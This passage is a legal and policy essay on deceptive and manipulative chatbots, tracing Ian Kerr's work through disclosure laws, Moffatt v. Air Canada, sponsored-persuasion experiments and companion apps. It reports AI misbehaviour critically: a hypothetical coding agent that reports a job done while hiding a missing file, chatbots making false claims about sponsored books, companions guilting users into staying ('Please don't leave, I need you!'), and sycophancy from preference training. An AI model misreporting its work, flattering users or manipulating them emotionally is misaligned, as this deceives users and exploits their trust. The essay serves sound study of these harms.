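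| Explained its data collection as a way to "enhance your experience" | Operators may not sell a child's information, or generally use it beyond what is necessary to provide the service, keep it safe or meet legal needs |

The rules still permit some personalization and friendliness. An operator may choose an advertisement based on an interest in products that the child expressed in the same session, so a girl who mentioned handbags could see a labelled advertisement for one. The restrictions on advertising in the chat do not cover product recommendations that she explicitly asks for. The restriction on memory does not stop a chatbot from using information it needs to identify her, which might include greeting her by name. The law also allows warmth, so a bot with a jokey manner and a taste for mochas could comply if it did not claim to have feelings or a special bond.

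Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. Families can sue over most of the rules on a chatbot's behaviour, but a purely financial loss must exceed $1,000 and emotional harm must amount to serious distress. A girl coaxed by a chatbot into buying a magazine would have no claim of her own. The data rules are mostly for prosecutors to enforce.

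Adam's Law deletes SB 243's special duties towards minors when it takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most of the replacements do not start until 1 July, as Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law*. On a plain reading, operators will owe children fewer specific duties during those six months than they do now.

Adults get none of this, which is the greater limitation from Kerr's point of view. His article was about consumers in general, and he was himself the customer Nicole irritated. Adam's Law also keeps the exemption for customer-service bots. A firm that used a modern Nicole only for customer service could therefore give it a memory and a flattering manner without coming under either companion chatbot law.

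### Does telling people make a difference?

Telling customers that they are dealing with a bot can greatly reduce sales. Luo, Tong, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Machines vs. Humans*, studied more than 6,200 customers of a financial services company who received sales calls from either human workers or a chatbot. The undisclosed chatbot sold as well as proficient workers and four times as well as inexperienced ones. Disclosing it at the start of the call cut purchases by more than 79.7 per cent. Customers who knew they were talking to a bot were curt and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic.

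This is strong evidence that companies can profit from hiding a bot's identity, which is the problem a disclosure rule would correct. It is less informative about Kerr's bots, because people assumed these callers were human, whereas Nicole's users knew from the start that they were typing to software. The drop was also smaller when disclosure came late in the conversation. It was smaller too among customers with experience of AI, which suggests that the effect may shrink as people get used to such systems.

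Experience within a single encounter does not always have that effect. In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (2019), Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues had people play a repeated game in which each side could cooperate or exploit the other. They told some players the truth about whether their partner was a bot and misled others. Bots were better than humans at getting people to cooperate, but lost that advantage when players knew their partner was a bot. The players' bias against bots persisted even as the bots kept cooperating.

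In a more recent experiment, *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani, Shi and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy. They told some participants that an AI had written it, told others that a human expert had, and gave the rest no label. The messages moved opinions by nearly 10 percentage points on average, and the labels had no significant effect on that change, even though more than nine in ten of those who saw a label believed it. People can therefore know that a message comes from a machine and still be persuaded by it. The study tested single written arguments on policy, with no conversation and nothing for sale, so it is only a rough guide to how people respond to a bot that chats with shoppers.

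Disclosure might even help the company collect personal information. In *It's only a computer* (2014), Lucas, Gratch, King and colleagues had people take a health-screening interview with an animated on-screen interviewer. Some participants believed that a person was operating it and others that it was automated. Those who believed it was automated reported less fear of revealing things about themselves and less effort to manage the impression they gave, and observers rated them as more willing to open up. This result is welcome for a doctor, but it also means that a company that sells advertising could record more about its users by honestly announcing that nobody is there. However, nobody in the study was selling anything, and users might react quite differently if they also learned that a marketing department could read their answers, which a notice under Article 50 need not tell them.

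### The free-speech objection

In the United States, disclosure laws must also survive the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech as well as restrict it. In *Regulating Bot Speech*, Lamo and Calo (2019) argue that enforcing a duty to announce a bot could expose anonymous speakers, though the duty looks mild at first because it censors nothing and does not name the person behind the account. If an account denies being a bot, the authorities may have to find out who runs it, and an anonymous human critic could lose her anonymity by proving that she is human. Lamo and Calo also warn that disclosure laws fit poorly with the harms lawmakers want to prevent and create mechanisms that governments and private platforms could later use for censorship. They see bots as a new medium that people also use for jokes, art and criticism.

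The objection is serious for political accounts and much weaker for Kerr's examples. Nicole's operator had its name at the top of the website, so disclosing that she was a bot would not have exposed an anonymous speaker. American courts also give commercial speech less protection than other speech. Since *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), states have been able to require factual, uncontroversial information in advertising where this is reasonably related to preventing deception, and a statement that a bot is a bot is plainly factual. SB 1001's narrow conditions make the law easy for sellers to satisfy, but they also make its commercial half easier to defend in court.

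That reply does not apply to all of Adam's Law. A duty to prevent "excessive praise or flattery" restricts what a chatbot can express, and a court would probably want a stronger justification for it than for a label. California can point to its interest in protecting children, but it could not use that argument to give adults the same protection from a false friend. This is an obstacle to any American law that tried to do everything Kerr's concern seems to call for.

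### When a company answers for its chatbot

Ordinary private law can apply to bots without a special category for them. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, an online body that hears small claims, ordered the airline to compensate a customer for wrong advice from its chatbot. Jake Moffatt's grandmother had died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that customers could travel first and apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The chatbot linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt paid $1,630.36 for two flights and applied within the 90 days, but got no refund.

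Moffatt claimed negligent misrepresentation, which required a duty of care, an untrue or misleading statement, carelessness in making it, reasonable reliance by the customer and a resulting loss. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who decided the case, took this to suggest that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was just part of the website, that Air Canada was responsible for everything on the site, and that customers did not have to check one part of it against another. He awarded $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees.

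Rivers reached the result that Kerr had favoured in 1999, when Kerr rejected treating programs as legal persons, but did so on simpler grounds than the law of agency. Identity disclosure did not affect the outcome. Both sides accepted that Moffatt had not been chatting with an employee, and Rivers still found it reasonable to rely on the answer. The decision does not bind courts, and Air Canada lost partly because it failed to produce the contract terms it relied on, but the reasoning would apply easily to Nicole. If the program had quoted the wrong licence fee and a customer had signed up because of it, NativeMinds could have had to pay the difference.

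The same claim would fail against ELLEgirlBuddy. Its stories and recommendations are no easier to treat as misrepresentation here than in contract law, and a girl who believed the stories lost no money by doing so. ActiveBuddy's logging involved no false statement to her unless its privacy policy counted as one, and even then she would have to prove a loss. Moffatt could calculate the loss because an Air Canada representative had quoted the approximate bereavement fare by telephone, and the airline gave no evidence of a different fare.

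## What does Kerr's article add to present debates about AI deception?

Kerr wrote about deception by deployers, the businesses or people that put a bot to use and benefit from what it says, and his article has a lot to offer on that subject but rather little on deception by models. People now use the phrase "AI deception" for both intended and unintended cases. ActiveBuddy's writers deliberately gave ELLEgirlBuddy a family and a crush, whereas nobody at Air Canada seems to have wanted its chatbot to give Jake Moffatt the wrong advice about fares. Much current safety research is about unintended deception, in which models mislead people, sometimes including their own developers.

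### When nobody meant the software to mislead

A coding agent, a program that writes and tests software for a user, could mislead that user without anyone intending it. For example, it might work around a missing file and report the job as done without mentioning the file. This may be closer to sloppiness than to lying, but a user who relied on the report would wrongly believe the job was finished. The company that sells the agent would gain nothing from the mistake and would probably want to fix it.

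Most of what Kerr and his co-authors proposed would not help here. Nobody is coaxing secrets out of the user, so rules on consent would make no difference, and the user already knows that the agent is a machine. Consumer protection law is more promising. Hartzog (2015), in *Unfair and Deceptive Robots*, quotes the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) test, which covers any material "representation, omission or practice" likely to mislead a reasonable consumer to their detriment. The test does not mention intent, so a company that sold a coding agent which regularly hid its failures might be held liable, much as Air Canada was for its chatbot.

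Kerr's call for research also applies here, although he wanted policymakers to study automated manipulation, and the agent in this example is more unreliable than manipulative. His work on how a program binds its user to third parties is less applicable, because the person a coding agent misleads is usually its own user.

### Selling through a chatbot's answers

Kerr expected businesses to use bots' conversational skills to influence what people bought, and the main AI products now carry advertising. According to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), Google extended advertising to its AI Overviews on desktop in May 2025, and OpenAI began piloting advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026. The pilot reportedly reached about $100 million in annualised revenue within six weeks.

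A chatbot can argue for an advertiser's product in its answer, rather than just show an advertisement nearby. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested how well this would work in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. They had 2,012 regular ebook readers choose a title from a catalogue of about 5,500, using either a search page or a chatbot that ran on one of five leading models. They secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored and varied how the system promoted them.

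| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Average accuracy in naming the promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page that listed them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that showed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

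The jump came from instructing the chatbots to persuade. Replacing the search page with a neutral chatbot made no significant difference, so conversation alone did not make people easier to steer. Because none of the chatbots posed as a friend, the experiment can't show what a persona like ELLEgirlBuddy's would add, but it does show that a company can sell very effectively without one.

The labels barely helped, since the fall from 61.2 to 55.5 per cent was not statistically significant. This casts more doubt on disclosure than the earlier experiment with policy arguments did, because these people were shopping and the notice told them about the sales pitch itself. However, the chatbots that hid their purpose sold far less than the ones that pushed products openly, so a company interested only in sales would have had little reason to choose concealment here.

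The models promoted sponsored books largely by talking down the others. They attached warnings to the other books or gave them a flat line or two, while their descriptions of sponsored books ran 67 words longer on average. Conversations with more of this were more likely to end in a sponsored choice, although Salvi and colleagues could not establish that it was the cause. This tactic may explain the remedy in the title of *Just Ask for a Table*, which reports that a user's prompt of about thirty tokens (words or parts of words) defeated sponsored recommendations in twelve models. A table gives every product roughly the same space, though few shoppers would think to ask for one.

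The models also occasionally made false claims about the books they were promoting. The researchers had told them to persuade but let them choose the tactics, so the deception came from both the deployer and the model. Kerr's approach works well here because it ties a program's actions to the business using it, and a business that tells a program to persuade can hardly object that it didn't choose the words.

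### Keeping people in the conversation

Companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI are closer to ELLEgirlBuddy, because they offer friendship or romance. Many make money from subscriptions, in-app purchases or advertising, so they benefit when people stay longer. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) examined what six popular apps did when a user tried to leave. For each app, they ran 200 conversations in which GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, played the user, exchanged four messages with a companion and then said goodbye.

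In five of the apps, 37.4 per cent of the replies used guilt, curiosity or some other pressure to keep the user from leaving. The share ranged from 13.5 per cent on Chai to 59 per cent on PolyBuzz. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon, which is what Nicole's script did when Kerr said he had no more questions. The sixth app, Flourish, a wellness service run as a public benefit corporation, produced no such replies.

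The audit recorded what the apps said but could not establish why they said it. A company might have written an instruction, trained its model to prolong conversations, or left it to imitate the clingy characters in its training data. On Character.AI, users create many of the characters themselves. Still, Flourish's record suggests that a company can avoid the behaviour, and one that knows about it and does nothing starts to look more like Kerr's deployers.

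De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether the tactics worked. They had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie, say goodbye, and then leave or stay as they liked. People sent an average of 0.23 further messages after an ordinary farewell, and 3.6 when Jessie replied that there was one more thing to say before they went. Every manipulative farewell kept people longer than the ordinary one did. Curiosity and anger, rather than enjoyment, explained the effect. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had written back, and found that three-quarters had repeated that they were leaving. More than two-fifths had replied politely, and one participant consoled the program with "You have been more than enough."

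This is the best support so far for Kerr's view that a persona can influence people who know they are talking to software. The immediate harm was small, about a minute and a half of extra chat in the most effective condition. In a final experiment, the same tactics made people more inclined to abandon an app and speak badly of it, so firms that use them run some commercial risk.

A companion app can also use affection to make sales. Figueroa (2026), in *The Limits of Artificial Companionship*, recounts Claire Boine's test of Replika, which she had set to friendship mode. Within three minutes of the download, and after sixteen messages, the companion wrote "I miss you" and offered a selfie. The picture was suggestive but blurred, and Boine needed a subscription to see it clearly.

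There is also some evidence for the cycle that Steeves and Kerr feared, in which bots get better at friendship by using what people tell them. De Freitas and colleagues cite research that traces sycophancy, a chatbot's habit of flattering users and echoing their beliefs, to training on people's preferences. Users' reactions can now make a model more charming without anyone scripting its replies. This only partly matches the cycle Steeves and Kerr described, because such training draws on what people in general prefer, while they worried about a company using one girl's confidences on that same girl.

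### Selling the chats

Steeves and Kerr thought advertisers would be the first to profit from what people confided to bots. A company could also sell the conversations themselves. For example, if the maker of a companion app went bankrupt, another firm could buy the whole business, including the users' chats.

The confidences would then have become a business asset without anyone lying. A user could have known that her companion was a program and that the company stored every message, without ever imagining that those messages would be sold to strangers.

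The fair information principles that Steeves and Kerr applied to ELLEgirlBuddy would limit the buyer in such a sale to the purposes for which users gave their information. A buyer that kept the same characters running could argue that nothing had changed, but one that searched the chats for advertising leads would need fresh consent. Kerr's later argument that people can generally withdraw consent to the use of their data would also matter, because a user might trust the old owner but not the new one.

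### Who took up Kerr's ideas?

The *Books* page of Ian Kerr's website claims that his 1999 and 2004 articles "paved the way for a new field", the law of robotics and AI. As evidence, it cites a 2011 book by Samir Chopra and Laurence White, *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents*, which sounds closer to the 1999 article on contracts than to the 2004 article on false friends. In any case, a scholar's own website is weak support for this claim. Citations are better evidence, and they show a narrower influence.

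The American law professor Ryan Calo cited Kerr's article in his 2009 draft of *People Can Be So Fake* but understated its scope. He grouped Kerr with scholars of data collection, and wrote that Kerr discussed bots "only in order to point out" that they could gather sensitive information on a mass scale. Kerr's own summary also mentions the illusion of friendship and misdirected consumers. Calo wanted a contrast with his own argument that humanlike software could harm privacy even if it collected nothing. His main example was Ms. Dewey, an actress on video who hosted a search page that Microsoft ran as a promotion. She tapped the screen if the user took too long. Calo worried that people who felt watched by such a figure would search less freely.

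Calo's 2014 article, *Digital Market Manipulation*, is much closer to Kerr's subject. It describes "disclosure ratcheting", in which a company uses a known human weakness to get people to reveal something about themselves, such as the kind of sales pitch they find hardest to resist, then uses what it has learned to get them to reveal more. Calo also cites experiments on reciprocity that are directly relevant to ELLEgirlBuddy's script. People were more likely to answer a personal question from a computer if it had first told them a fact about itself, such as the year it was made. This helps explain how a chatty persona could get people to reveal more, even though humanlike interfaces often make them say less. But Calo built the theory on work by Jon Hanson and Douglas Kysar about how firms exploit consumers' irrational habits, so its similarity to Kerr's argument doesn't prove that Kerr influenced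 it.

Hartzog draws on Kerr more directly. He quotes the 2004 article's warning that some businesses were using bots "to garner trust where no such trust is warranted", and calls this squarely a consumer protection issue. He updates the warning with the example of Rocco, an imaginary robot vacuum cleaner that has served a family for years and told them jokes. One day Rocco coughs, looks up with round eyes and says it will die unless Daddy buys a software upgrade.

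Kerr thought that this sort of influence had gone beyond existing ideas about misrepresentation and undue influence, but Hartzog thinks that the FTC's powers are broad enough, because the agency can act against unfair sales tactics as well as false statements. Its policy covers sellers who take advantage of "an obstacle to the free exercise of consumer decisionmaking", and a family's attachment to Rocco could count as one. However, the injury must be substantial, outweigh any benefits, and be one that consumers could not reasonably have avoided. On that last point, a company could argue that its users were free to close the app. Hartzog himself calls robots that nudge people the "murkiest" area for the agency.

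Figueroa reaches a conclusion similar to Kerr's without citing him. He wants a firm line between commercial and non-commercial conversation, and would prohibit undisclosed promotion in a companion's affectionate or supportive exchanges. He relies mainly on consumer law, including the European rules against misleading omissions, which can apply when a trader hides the commercial purpose of a message.

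The warmest praise for the article comes from Jotwell's memorial collection, where Darling calls Kerr "truly visionary" and Hartzog describes his insights into humanlike bots as prescient. These are tributes to a dead colleague from a fairly small circle. Kerr had founded the We Robot conference with Calo and Michael Froomkin, and Hartzog's 2015 article thanks Calo, Darling, Froomkin and that year's conference participants. Darling and Hartzog are right that Kerr saw the problem early, given what companies have since built, but it doesn't follow that later scholars got the idea from him.

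### What is wrong with a likeable machine?

People can enjoy artificial company without being fooled. In the 1960s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum built ELIZA, a simple program that answered people with open-ended questions. As Figueroa recounts, Weizenbaum's secretary knew it was a program but still asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it privately. Earlier work by De Freitas and other colleagues found that AI companions can relieve loneliness, largely because people feel heard. People don't generally think that a reader who cries over a novel has been cheated. An adult who likes hearing affectionate messages from Replika could reasonably say that she hasn't been cheated either, and might resent a law that treated her as unable to choose her own company.

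Likeable sellers are not new either. Calo sets out the sceptic's case that marketers have always tried to persuade and that critics have always found the latest technique alarming. A good salesperson reads a customer's mood and adjusts the pitch, and Hartzog accepts that many robots that mislead people may do no more than this. The book experiment also partly supports the sceptic. When offered a dollar in place of their book, people whom a chatbot had persuaded kept the book about as often as everyone else did. Even after the researchers explained the persuasion, the share who kept it fell by only about five percentage points, or roughly one in seven of those who had wanted it.

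These are good reasons not to condemn friendly bots in general, but they don't excuse a bot that hides whose interests it serves. Figueroa imagines a companion that responds to a user's low self-esteem with sympathy and then recommends a beauty product, without saying that the recommendation is an advertisement. Even if everything it said about the product were true, it would still mislead the user, because she would think the advice was for her benefit. A human friend who secretly earned a commission would mislead her in the same way.

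Figueroa's ban would deal with that case, but he concedes that companion apps have not yet fully adopted such advertising, so the ban would be largely a precaution. It would also not settle whether companions should be allowed to promote products when they disclose it. Labels did little to protect shoppers from a persuasive chatbot in the book experiment, which is a reason to keep sponsors out of these conversations altogether. But advertising can pay for free access, and some lonely people could not afford a subscription.

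Other uses of friendliness are exploitative even though they create no false belief. Jessie's users knew that they were talking to a chatbot, and most of those who wrote back still wanted to leave. A reply such as "Please don't leave, I need you!" made it awkward to go but gave them no reason to stay. Readers who want to close a novel don't face that pressure. The same objection applies to Rocco's cough, and to a bot that tries to sell a user something by bringing up what she confided. A shop assistant might do this once with one customer, but a company can store what users confide indefinitely and try the same approach on millions of people. The word "deception" is too narrow for much of this behavior, and Kerr's concern with misplaced trust covers more of it.

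One way to tell harmless friendliness from harmful friendliness is to ask whether the user would still accept it after someone explained the whole arrangement, including who pays and what happens to her messages. A cheerful customer-service bot would usually pass, and so would a companion that someone pays for and enjoys. The test works less well for children, who may not understand the explanation, and for people who have grown attached, since someone who has talked to the same companion every night for a year might agree to almost anything to keep it.
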